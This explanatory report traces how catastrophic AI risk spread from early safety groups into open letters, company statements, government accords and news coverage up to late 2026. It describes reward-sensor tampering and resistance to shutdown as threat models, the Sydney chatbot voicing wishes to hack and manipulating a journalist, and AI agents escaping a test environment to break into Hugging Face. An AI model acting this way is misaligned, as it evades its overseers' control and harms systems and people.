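# How governments, the press and universities took up catastrophic AI risk, and what this did to the older AI safety communities

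## Who worried about catastrophic AI risk before 2023

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through misuse or its own behaviour. Existential risk is the most extreme form of this risk, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people, started by someone with an AI system's help, would be catastrophic but probably not existential. Until 2023, a small set of researchers, donors and online communities did most of the work on both. That spring, scientists, company heads, journalists and governments began to take up the subject, and the position of the older communities changed with it.

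In the broad sense, AI safety means preventing harm from any kind of AI system, including a faulty medical tool. Many writers use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic harm from future systems. The paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives examples of sources that start from the broad sense but still use the narrow one. People who worked on catastrophic risk before 2023 mostly used the term in the narrow sense. AI alignment is an even narrower term for the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

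### Misuse and loss of control

The simpler worry is misuse, in which the AI works exactly as its user wants. The usual examples are biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. AI could speed up the development of other powerful technologies, and in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky feared what terrorists or authoritarian rulers might do with them. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's largest donor, thought the potential damage "nearly limitless".

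Loss of control does not require ill will, because the goal a programmer writes down for a system may differ from the one the programmer meant. Karnofsky illustrated this with a program that learns Atari games by trial and error, with the score as its reward. A far more capable system with access to the outside world might get a high score by altering the sensor that reports it, then stopping anyone from switching the system off or changing the sensor back. This would solve the problem as written. A weaker version could pass every test, because the behavior would appear only once the system was capable enough to carry it out. Karnofsky did not think a global catastrophe of this kind was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes justified a major commitment anyway.

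Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, divided the risks differently, separating misalignment from "strategic" risks, which come from how influential actors might react to advanced AI (Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*). A race between two states fits more easily among strategic risks than under misuse.

### The older safety communities

Mathematicians raised the problem long before anyone organised around it. In 1965 I. J. Good proposed that a machine clever enough to improve itself would keep doing so and leave human intelligence far behind, in an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000 to build such a machine and make it friendly. According to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, the institute began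 working on the dangers instead in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study all kinds of existential risk.

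Yudkowsky also wrote essays, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. Their readers became the rationalists, people who wanted to reason better, liked to put numbers on their beliefs and were willing to accept inconvenient conclusions. The circle was small, and it had ties to people trying to build the technology it feared. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, founders of the AI company DeepMind, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. DeepMind was the first company whose stated mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks.

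Effective altruism began with charitable giving. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the idea as treating ethics like a maths problem, and that maths led the movement to AI. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, also count everyone who might live later, which makes the figure enormous. One objection is that with numbers this large, almost any guess about the future can outweigh a certain good today. Karnofsky's case did not depend on distant generations, though. He put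 the chance of AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution at 10% or more within 20 years, and observed that very few people were working on what might go wrong.

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016 and had granted $330 million in the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Its grants paid for research, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, so one foundation's view of what mattered reached most of the field. One of the new organisations was Washington's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which started in 2019 with $55 million.

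The foundation took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of its history the foundation had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and that it now wanted other donors too. By then Tuna and Moskovitz had given over $4 billion through it to all causes, including malaria and farm animal welfare. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted" AI safety from 2015. That claim is fair about money but less so about ideas, since MIRI was already fifteen years old in 2015.

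The new money went largely to people who disagreed with MIRI. The circles around Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought alignment was extremely hard and expected AI progress to eventually accelerate sharply. If they are right, researchers will have little chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems and will need the theory beforehand. Karnofsky and the researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei expected gradual progress and an easier problem, which makes it sensible to experiment on the best systems available, which companies owned. Christiano and Amodei each led safety work at OpenAI, a laboratory Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in December 2015 to build AGI for everyone's benefit. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left to start a competitor, Anthropic, while Christiano set up the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

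People already disagreed about whether this closeness to the companies did good. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Critics inside the movement argued that the grant had sped up the AI development they feared. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave the foundation a say in how the company treated safety. The dispute was never settled, because no one can know what would have happened without the grant.

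People entered the field through online communities, careers advice and training programmes rather than through a university department. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnographic study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces the field's growth to career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read LessWrong, talk to an adviser at 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers charity, take an online course, and then apply for a grant or for a place on SERI MATS, a six-month programme that paired newcomers with experienced mentors. Many came through effective altruism, as Frazier, writing from outside the field, noted in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024). As late as 2021, the field had workshops at the big machine-learning conferences but no independent conference, according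 to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021).

This suited a subject that universities mostly ignored, but it had drawbacks. Funders had no degrees or track records to go by, so they had to judge applicants by other signs, and the community relied heavily on trust and reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the ethnography for this reliance and for its warning of an intellectual monoculture. Much of the work appeared on forums without formal peer review. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Karnofsky had listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations in 2016.

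### Why the early warnings produced no government programmes

The older communities tried to reach a wider audience. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Over 8,000 people signed the resulting open letter for safe and beneficial AI, according to Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*. Musk gave the institute $10 million. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers endorsed. One principle names catastrophic and existential risks and calls for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact" (Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent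 AI?*).

None of this gave government ministers much to act on. The letter came with a research agenda, and the principle doesn't specify who should do the planning. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, complained that writers on the subject had treated it as a technical problem and ignored the political and economic system. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) were among the exceptions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, they worked out what good policy would need to achieve, but even they introduced superintelligent AI as a "speculative prospect".

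The main donor also did not want governments to act yet. Karnofsky thought that regulation at the time would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it might slow useful systems that posed little danger or drive research abroad. He also feared that exaggerated press coverage could lead to bad rules, and that AI researchers who opposed those rules might then refuse to discuss the risks. The views of mainstream researchers gave this fear some basis. His staff approached 35 AI researchers they did not already know well, especially sceptics, and 25 agreed to talk. Most of those who talked had never given the matter much time. Few were strongly opposed, though some of the likeliest opponents had declined to talk.

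Officials who looked into the question decided it could wait. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by a committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council, judged general AI to be at least decades away and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The committee reasoned that the right near-term policies are almost the same whether or not the fears are sound: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on the rest. This was a reasonable view in 2016, but it holds only while no measure is worth taking for the extreme risks alone. A public laboratory that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities is arguably worth having for that reason. President Obama gave a similar answer when *Wired* asked him about Musk and Bostrom, in an exchange that the Future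 of Humanity Institute reprinted. He said his directive to his security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and that they should watch for hostile actors breaking into systems.

A government that had wanted to do more about AI risk would have struggled to find staff. Baum (2016) pointed out that computer science had less of a tradition of policy work than biotechnology or nuclear engineering, that many people in technology were libertarian, and that high private-sector salaries kept experts out of public service.

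Among governments, Britain's came closest to taking up catastrophic AI risk before 2023. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but the actions it planned in response were modest. The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, and officials would consult security experts and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophes. The strategy left open whether AI needed new cross-sector rules.

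### AI ethics

Governments were working on AI policy in these years. By 2020 the AI community had contributed to over 30 national and international strategies, according to Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By then the European Commission also had a group of 52 experts writing ethics guidelines. Belfield gives the activism of 2015 some credit for shaping the terms of the debate. But officials most readily took up ideas from AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy centred on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power.

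AI ethics developed separately from AI safety, with its own founders and institutions. Belfield dates the group Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning to December 2014, the Algorithmic Justice League to November 2016 and the AI Now Institute to November 2017. People in AI ethics came from law, sociology, philosophy and science studies as well as computing, and they disagreed with safety researchers, at times bitterly, about which harms deserved attention. The two literatures often share words such as "alignment" but differ in motivation and scope, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) observes.

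The ethics researchers had a practical advantage with governments. Belfield argues that experts persuade officials more easily when there are respected numbers, such as data on how often machine-learning systems make mistakes or show bias. An ethics researcher could test a product already on sale and report its error rate for different groups of people, but no one could test a superintelligence this way. Campos and Schiff find that a large section on ethics had become standard in government documents on AI by the early 2020s.

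### FTX and ChatGPT

For most of 2022 the older communities seemed to be growing richer. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor, and his FTX Future Fund began to pay for AI safety work that year. The team from FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research also led a large investment round in Anthropic, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund collapsed with it, and the projects it had started faced an uncertain future. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had explained his pursuit of wealth with the movement's idea of earning more in order to give more, so critics could treat the fraud as a product of its philosophy. Open Philanthropy could replace some of the money, but it could do less to repair the movement's reputation.

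OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Until then, people had discussed AI mostly in specialist circles. Soon students were handing in essays written with a chatbot, and a *New York Times* journalist described how another chatbot had tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Politicians and reporters wanted someone to explain what was going on. Campos and Schiff describe a surge of demands on the few experts available. The field then numbered in the hundreds, and its largest donor had worried seven years earlier about attracting too much attention.

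## Public warnings by scientists and company heads

In early 2023, a minister who wanted to discuss the risk of human extinction from AI had few people to cite. Bostrom was a philosopher and Yudkowsky an essayist. Musk and Hawking had voiced the same fear years earlier, but neither was an AI researcher. An official who brought it up could look foolish, so colleagues who privately agreed also had reason to keep quiet.

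A public warning can make catastrophic AI risk easier to raise if the right people sign it. A reporter gets an event to cover and an expert to quote, and an official can point to the signatories instead of defending the argument alone. The warning also creates common knowledge: everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Suppose ten advisers in a ministry each suspect that AI could be catastrophic, but assume the other nine would laugh. An anonymous survey might find that all ten are worried, but they will stay silent if nobody circulates the results. Once a newspaper reports on its front page that famous computer scientists share the worry, each adviser can assume that the others have seen it. Mentioning it at the next meeting is then much less risky.

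Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners circulated both short statements that demanded nothing and texts that made specific demands. Rivals who disagree about most things can still sign a statement without demands. A specific demand puts some of them off, but it gives a government something to act on. The heads of the leading companies mostly signed texts that required little of them.

### The pause letter and Hinton's resignation

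On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit their compliance. "Society has hit pause on other technologies", the letter argued, citing human cloning as one example.

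The Future of Life Institute soon had to explain, in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), that its request applied only to the few laboratories that could train a model larger than GPT-4. The request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories a week after the letter's date. The most famous were Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, gave the list scientific credibility. Two heads of AI companies signed early: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a smaller laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose work the pause would have interrupted most, did not sign.

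None of the leading laboratories stopped training after the letter, and no government made them. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter called for every important laboratory to stop together, in a way that others could check, but its drafters had no means of bringing this about. A company that stopped alone would have lost ground to its competitors. The letter did put the idea of a moratorium on AI training into newspapers that had rarely discussed the subject.

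On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after a decade there. Hinton's work on neural networks underlies most current AI, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted responsibly. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

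Hinton had not signed the March letter, and he made no policy demand when he resigned. His resignation carried weight because critics could dismiss Yudkowsky as an outsider and Musk as a showman, but they could hardly tell Hinton that he did not understand neural networks. Resigning was not much of a sacrifice at 75, but it freed him from an employer with AI products to sell, which became useful when people began to question the motives of everyone else issuing warnings.

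### Twenty-two words on extinction

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, released a signed statement that, unlike the March letter, was only one sentence long. *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the release was timed to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden.

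In a preamble to the sentence, the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion". They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took these risks seriously.

Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* explains why Hendrycks wrote "extinction" instead of "existential risk". Hendrycks thought readers would treat the older term like a Rorschach test and see whatever they liked in it, perhaps a ruined economy. "Extinction" was hard to misread, but it left out futures in which people survive and permanently lose control of their affairs. Hendrycks acknowledged that many of the people involved were also thinking of other risks.

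More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) groups them by expertise or position. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed the leading laboratories. Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Other signatories were professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, US congressman Ted Lieu, and former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. The center confirmed each name by email or personal contact.

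Meta's leaders were conspicuously absent from the signatories. LeCun, its chief scientist and the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, called the predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous". The statement therefore showed that a large and eminent part of the field was worried, but not that the field as a whole agreed.

The two-page March letter demanded a specific action within a specific time, and none of the three leading laboratories backed it. All three backed the May statement, which is one sentence long and demands nothing of anyone in particular. DW noted that the statement named no particular dangers, no remedies and nobody responsible for finding them. A government could agree with all of it and still not know what to do, and Altman could sign it without changing anything at OpenAI.

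The statement probably worked because it said so little. It could not have secured a pause, but there are signs that it made the subject respectable. Heaven judged two weeks later that once-extreme views had become mainstream talking points. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society and a critic of the extinction argument, told him that the chorus of concern had become "too loud to be ignored". The president of the European Commission quoted the statement in a speech that September. It is hard to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT or of Hinton's interviews earlier in May, but it gave officials a text to quote, which they had lacked in April.

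People in or close to the older safety communities had organised both texts. Most of the famous signatories had played no part in those communities before 2023, and their names gave the warnings an authority that MIRI had not gained in two decades.

### Were the companies advertising?

On the day the statement appeared, Goudarzi asked why people would go on building and releasing AI if they feared it so much, since it is not a natural disaster like a tsunami. Critics answered that a warning can double as an advertisement, because a machine that might end the world must be very powerful, and people will pay for a powerful machine. They also suggested that company heads might want rules, because licences and compulsory tests cost money, which OpenAI could afford more easily than a start-up could.

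Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of pointing at an imaginary monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and pollution of the information ecosystem. Burrell similarly complained that talk of extinction implies AI has done no serious harm yet. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious" and saw no more evidence for the risk than there had been in 1950.

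Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but when the European Union drafted some, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe, DW reported. He later partly retreated, but the threat gave critics material. He may have preferred rules about hypothetical future systems to rules about products on sale, or he may have favoured regulation and sincerely thought this particular law was a bad one.

The suspicion that the warnings were marketing fits the scientists less well. Hinton had just left Google, Russell and most of the other professors on the list had no AI product to sell, and a specialist in nuclear policy gains nothing if investors overrate chatbots. The companies can also hardly have invented the worry to sell chatbots, because it is older than they are. MIRI had turned to the dangers ten years before OpenAI existed, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on the safety problems of AI in 2016,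 when he had no company to promote. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began among people who already had the worry.

The professors' honesty doesn't show that the executives on the same list had no commercial motive, since a person can believe a warning and also profit from it. Some of the people who dismissed the warnings had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who thought the debate "an absurd use of our time", ran the AI company Cohere. Both firms would have been subject to any rules that followed. Bender and Whittaker had no such stake, so their criticism should be taken more seriously.

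Altman's financial motives don't determine whether the danger is real, which has to be judged on the arguments. Bengio had set out his shortly before the statement. He expected AI systems to be able to pursue goals in the outside world before long, and DW summarised four ways in which this might harm people. A malicious user could order the harm. A careless one could describe a goal badly. The system might adopt intermediate goals of its own that did too much harm in achieving the task. Competition among systems might also favour the more selfish ones, as it does among animals.

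A company's actions after a warning are better evidence of its motives than the warning itself, because a company could have almost any motive for making a statement that requires no sacrifice. If it then accepts delay, lost revenue or unwelcome scrutiny, the warning is less likely to have been marketing.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to match the brevity of the May statement while demanding more than the March letter. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build such systems safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. The stated concerns range from economic obsolescence and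 lost liberties to human extinction, so the organisers dropped the narrow focus that Hendrycks chose in 2023.

Russell, who signed, denied that this was a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" and described it, in a comment reported by The Daily Beast, as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is fair in principle, because the prohibition ends when the conditions are met. In practice the conditions are demanding, and a company that believed it had met them would call a continued prohibition a ban. The short text does not specify who would measure scientific consensus or how much public support would count as strong.

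More than 700 people had signed the statement at its launch, including Prince Harry and Richard Branson, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, but the signatories were more politically varied than before. The Future of Life Institute listed Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right alongside Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations. It also listed Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and seven former members of Congress. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's count of signatories later reached almost 65,000, and by June 2026 it was 134,015.

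Support from the companies fell again. Mostaque and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not, although all three had signed a warning about the risk of extinction two years earlier. Someone could agree that superintelligence might kill everyone and still think a prohibition unworkable, because a rival state might ignore it. But the companies were also spending heavily to build superintelligence. No government enacted the prohibition.

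The statement showed that worry about superintelligence could unite people who shared no other politics. This matters more to an elected politician than another professor's signature, because a politician who repeats the warning can cite allies in either party.

### September 2026

By the summer of 2026, some company heads had begun to talk about slowing down. Anthropic called in June for the industry to slow or suspend development, and Altman suggested in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

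There had also been accidents. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced, about a week apart, that models had got into real computer systems without permission. Reporters could now describe a real case of what the signatories had asked people to imagine in 2023, a system slipping out of its developers' control, even if it had done little damage.

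On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

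Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure of the race, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making this decision by themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

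Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied to the resignation by writing that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". His admission that there is no plan yet is more informative than his estimate, because nobody can check the estimate and he was in a position to know whether a plan existed.

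Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and his denial is easy to believe. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had long presented itself as the careful company. Having an employee tell 100 million people that it was reckless helped neither the sale nor that image. Coxon was less famous than Hinton, and in 2023 the resignation of someone so little known might have gone almost unnoticed. By 2026 his readers had heard similar warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the company heads themselves, and had just read about the Hugging Face break-in.

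Four days later Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

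Amodei wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, but not to slowing down alone. Amodei said explicitly that limiting the rate of progress would not mean halting training.

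He still thought the pause that people had asked for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive or act in the world coherently. Aligning them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two of studying today's models would be worthwhile. The argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it does not apply to the 2023 letter's other request, for shared rules and audits. Laboratories can prepare both before their models become dangerous, and both take time.

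Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Musk replied "Dario is right" and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Altman also promised access for outside evaluators. When reporters asked President Trump about the fears, he dismissed them as things that "won't happen".

The warnings again raised the suspicion that they served the commercial interests of the companies making them. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Quartz had likewise treated an earlier essay by Amodei as partly a "positioning statement". There were more grounds for this suspicion than in 2023, because Anthropic was now requesting government action. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China,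 and to pass a national testing law with the power to stop unsafe models. Chip controls would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors. Amodei noted that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a market leader would also want. However, a testing law would bind Anthropic too, and outside evaluators can embarrass a company that gives them access.

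### What the companies have done since

SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September. They agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord came with encouragement to build more data centres, although Amodei had asked for limits on the rate of progress.

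Anthropic did carry out its own commitment. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR may publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators.

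In a separate review, METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported on 5 November that METR had concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress on benchmarks over the past year roughly matched that of the two years from October 2023. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself was causing much of the acceleration. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

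The finding gives no sign that the company had begun to slow, but it does not prove that Amodei had broken his word. Most of the year in question came before the essay, he had not promised to slow down alone, and he had warned of faster progress through AI. METR added that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks that are harder to grade.

The review is also a useful test of outside evaluation. METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. It publicly contradicted Anthropic shortly before a planned stock-market listing, which is hard to explain as marketing. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, so the company still controlled part of what outsiders could learn.

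In November, Amodei went further on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. He announced that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps in line with these principles. He still considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

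The accord had set no dates, but on 3 December the White House published some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter had wanted outside experts to audit the laboratories during a pause in training, whereas under this timetable the companies would hire auditors while training continued.

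## How the press covered the risk and what the public came to believe

Most people learned of these warnings from the news rather than from the texts. Critics soon complained that talk of extinction dominated the reporting on AI and drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Researchers have since tested both complaints, and pollsters have recorded what the public came to believe.

### From the technology pages to general news

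In February 2023 Microsoft let testers try a new version of its Bing search engine, which included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, chatted with it for two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to be free and alive, and listed destructive acts such as hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. Later it declared its love for Roose and insisted that he did not love his wife. The *Times* ran his account on its front page and published the whole transcript online.

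The conversation was weak evidence that a catastrophe was coming. Roose had steered the chatbot towards dark material, a language model tends to continue in the style of what came before, and this one had no means of hacking anything. The conversation was better evidence that Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, had released a product without knowing how it would behave in a long exchange. Within days, Microsoft limited chats to five questions. Anyone could now read Roose's transcript to see how a system might depart from its makers' intentions, which Karnofsky had needed a hypothetical machine to explain.

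On 29 March, a week after the date of the pause letter, *Time* published an essay in which Yudkowsky called for a shutdown. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted states to track sales of advanced chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

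Yudkowsky had published mostly on blogs and forums for two decades, but now *Time*, a mass-market magazine, was carrying his argument in full. That week a Fox News reporter put his prediction to the White House press secretary at a televised briefing, and people in the room laughed. The idea evidently still sounded strange in Washington two months before the extinction statement. The essay also caused trouble for the older safety communities. Critics quoted its line about airstrikes as a call for violence, and Yudkowsky had to explain that he meant states enforcing an agreement. In June *Time* put the words "The End of Humanity" on its cover.

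*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. The researchers collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, CNN, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. At Fox News, only about 1% of the articles came from before the release. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the real growth could be somewhat smaller.

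### How much of the coverage was about extinction?

Ryazanov and colleagues also examined how often the articles presented AI as dangerous. They used software to label the 49,120 sentences that mention AI by the kinds of situation their words evoke, such as someone warning about something. Linguists call these kinds of situation semantic frames. After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the frame for warnings became three times as common.

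This change in share was much smaller than the growth in total coverage. On these figures, the number of articles that used some language of danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, the number would still have reached about 317. Readers saw many more alarming articles about AI mainly because the press covered AI more.

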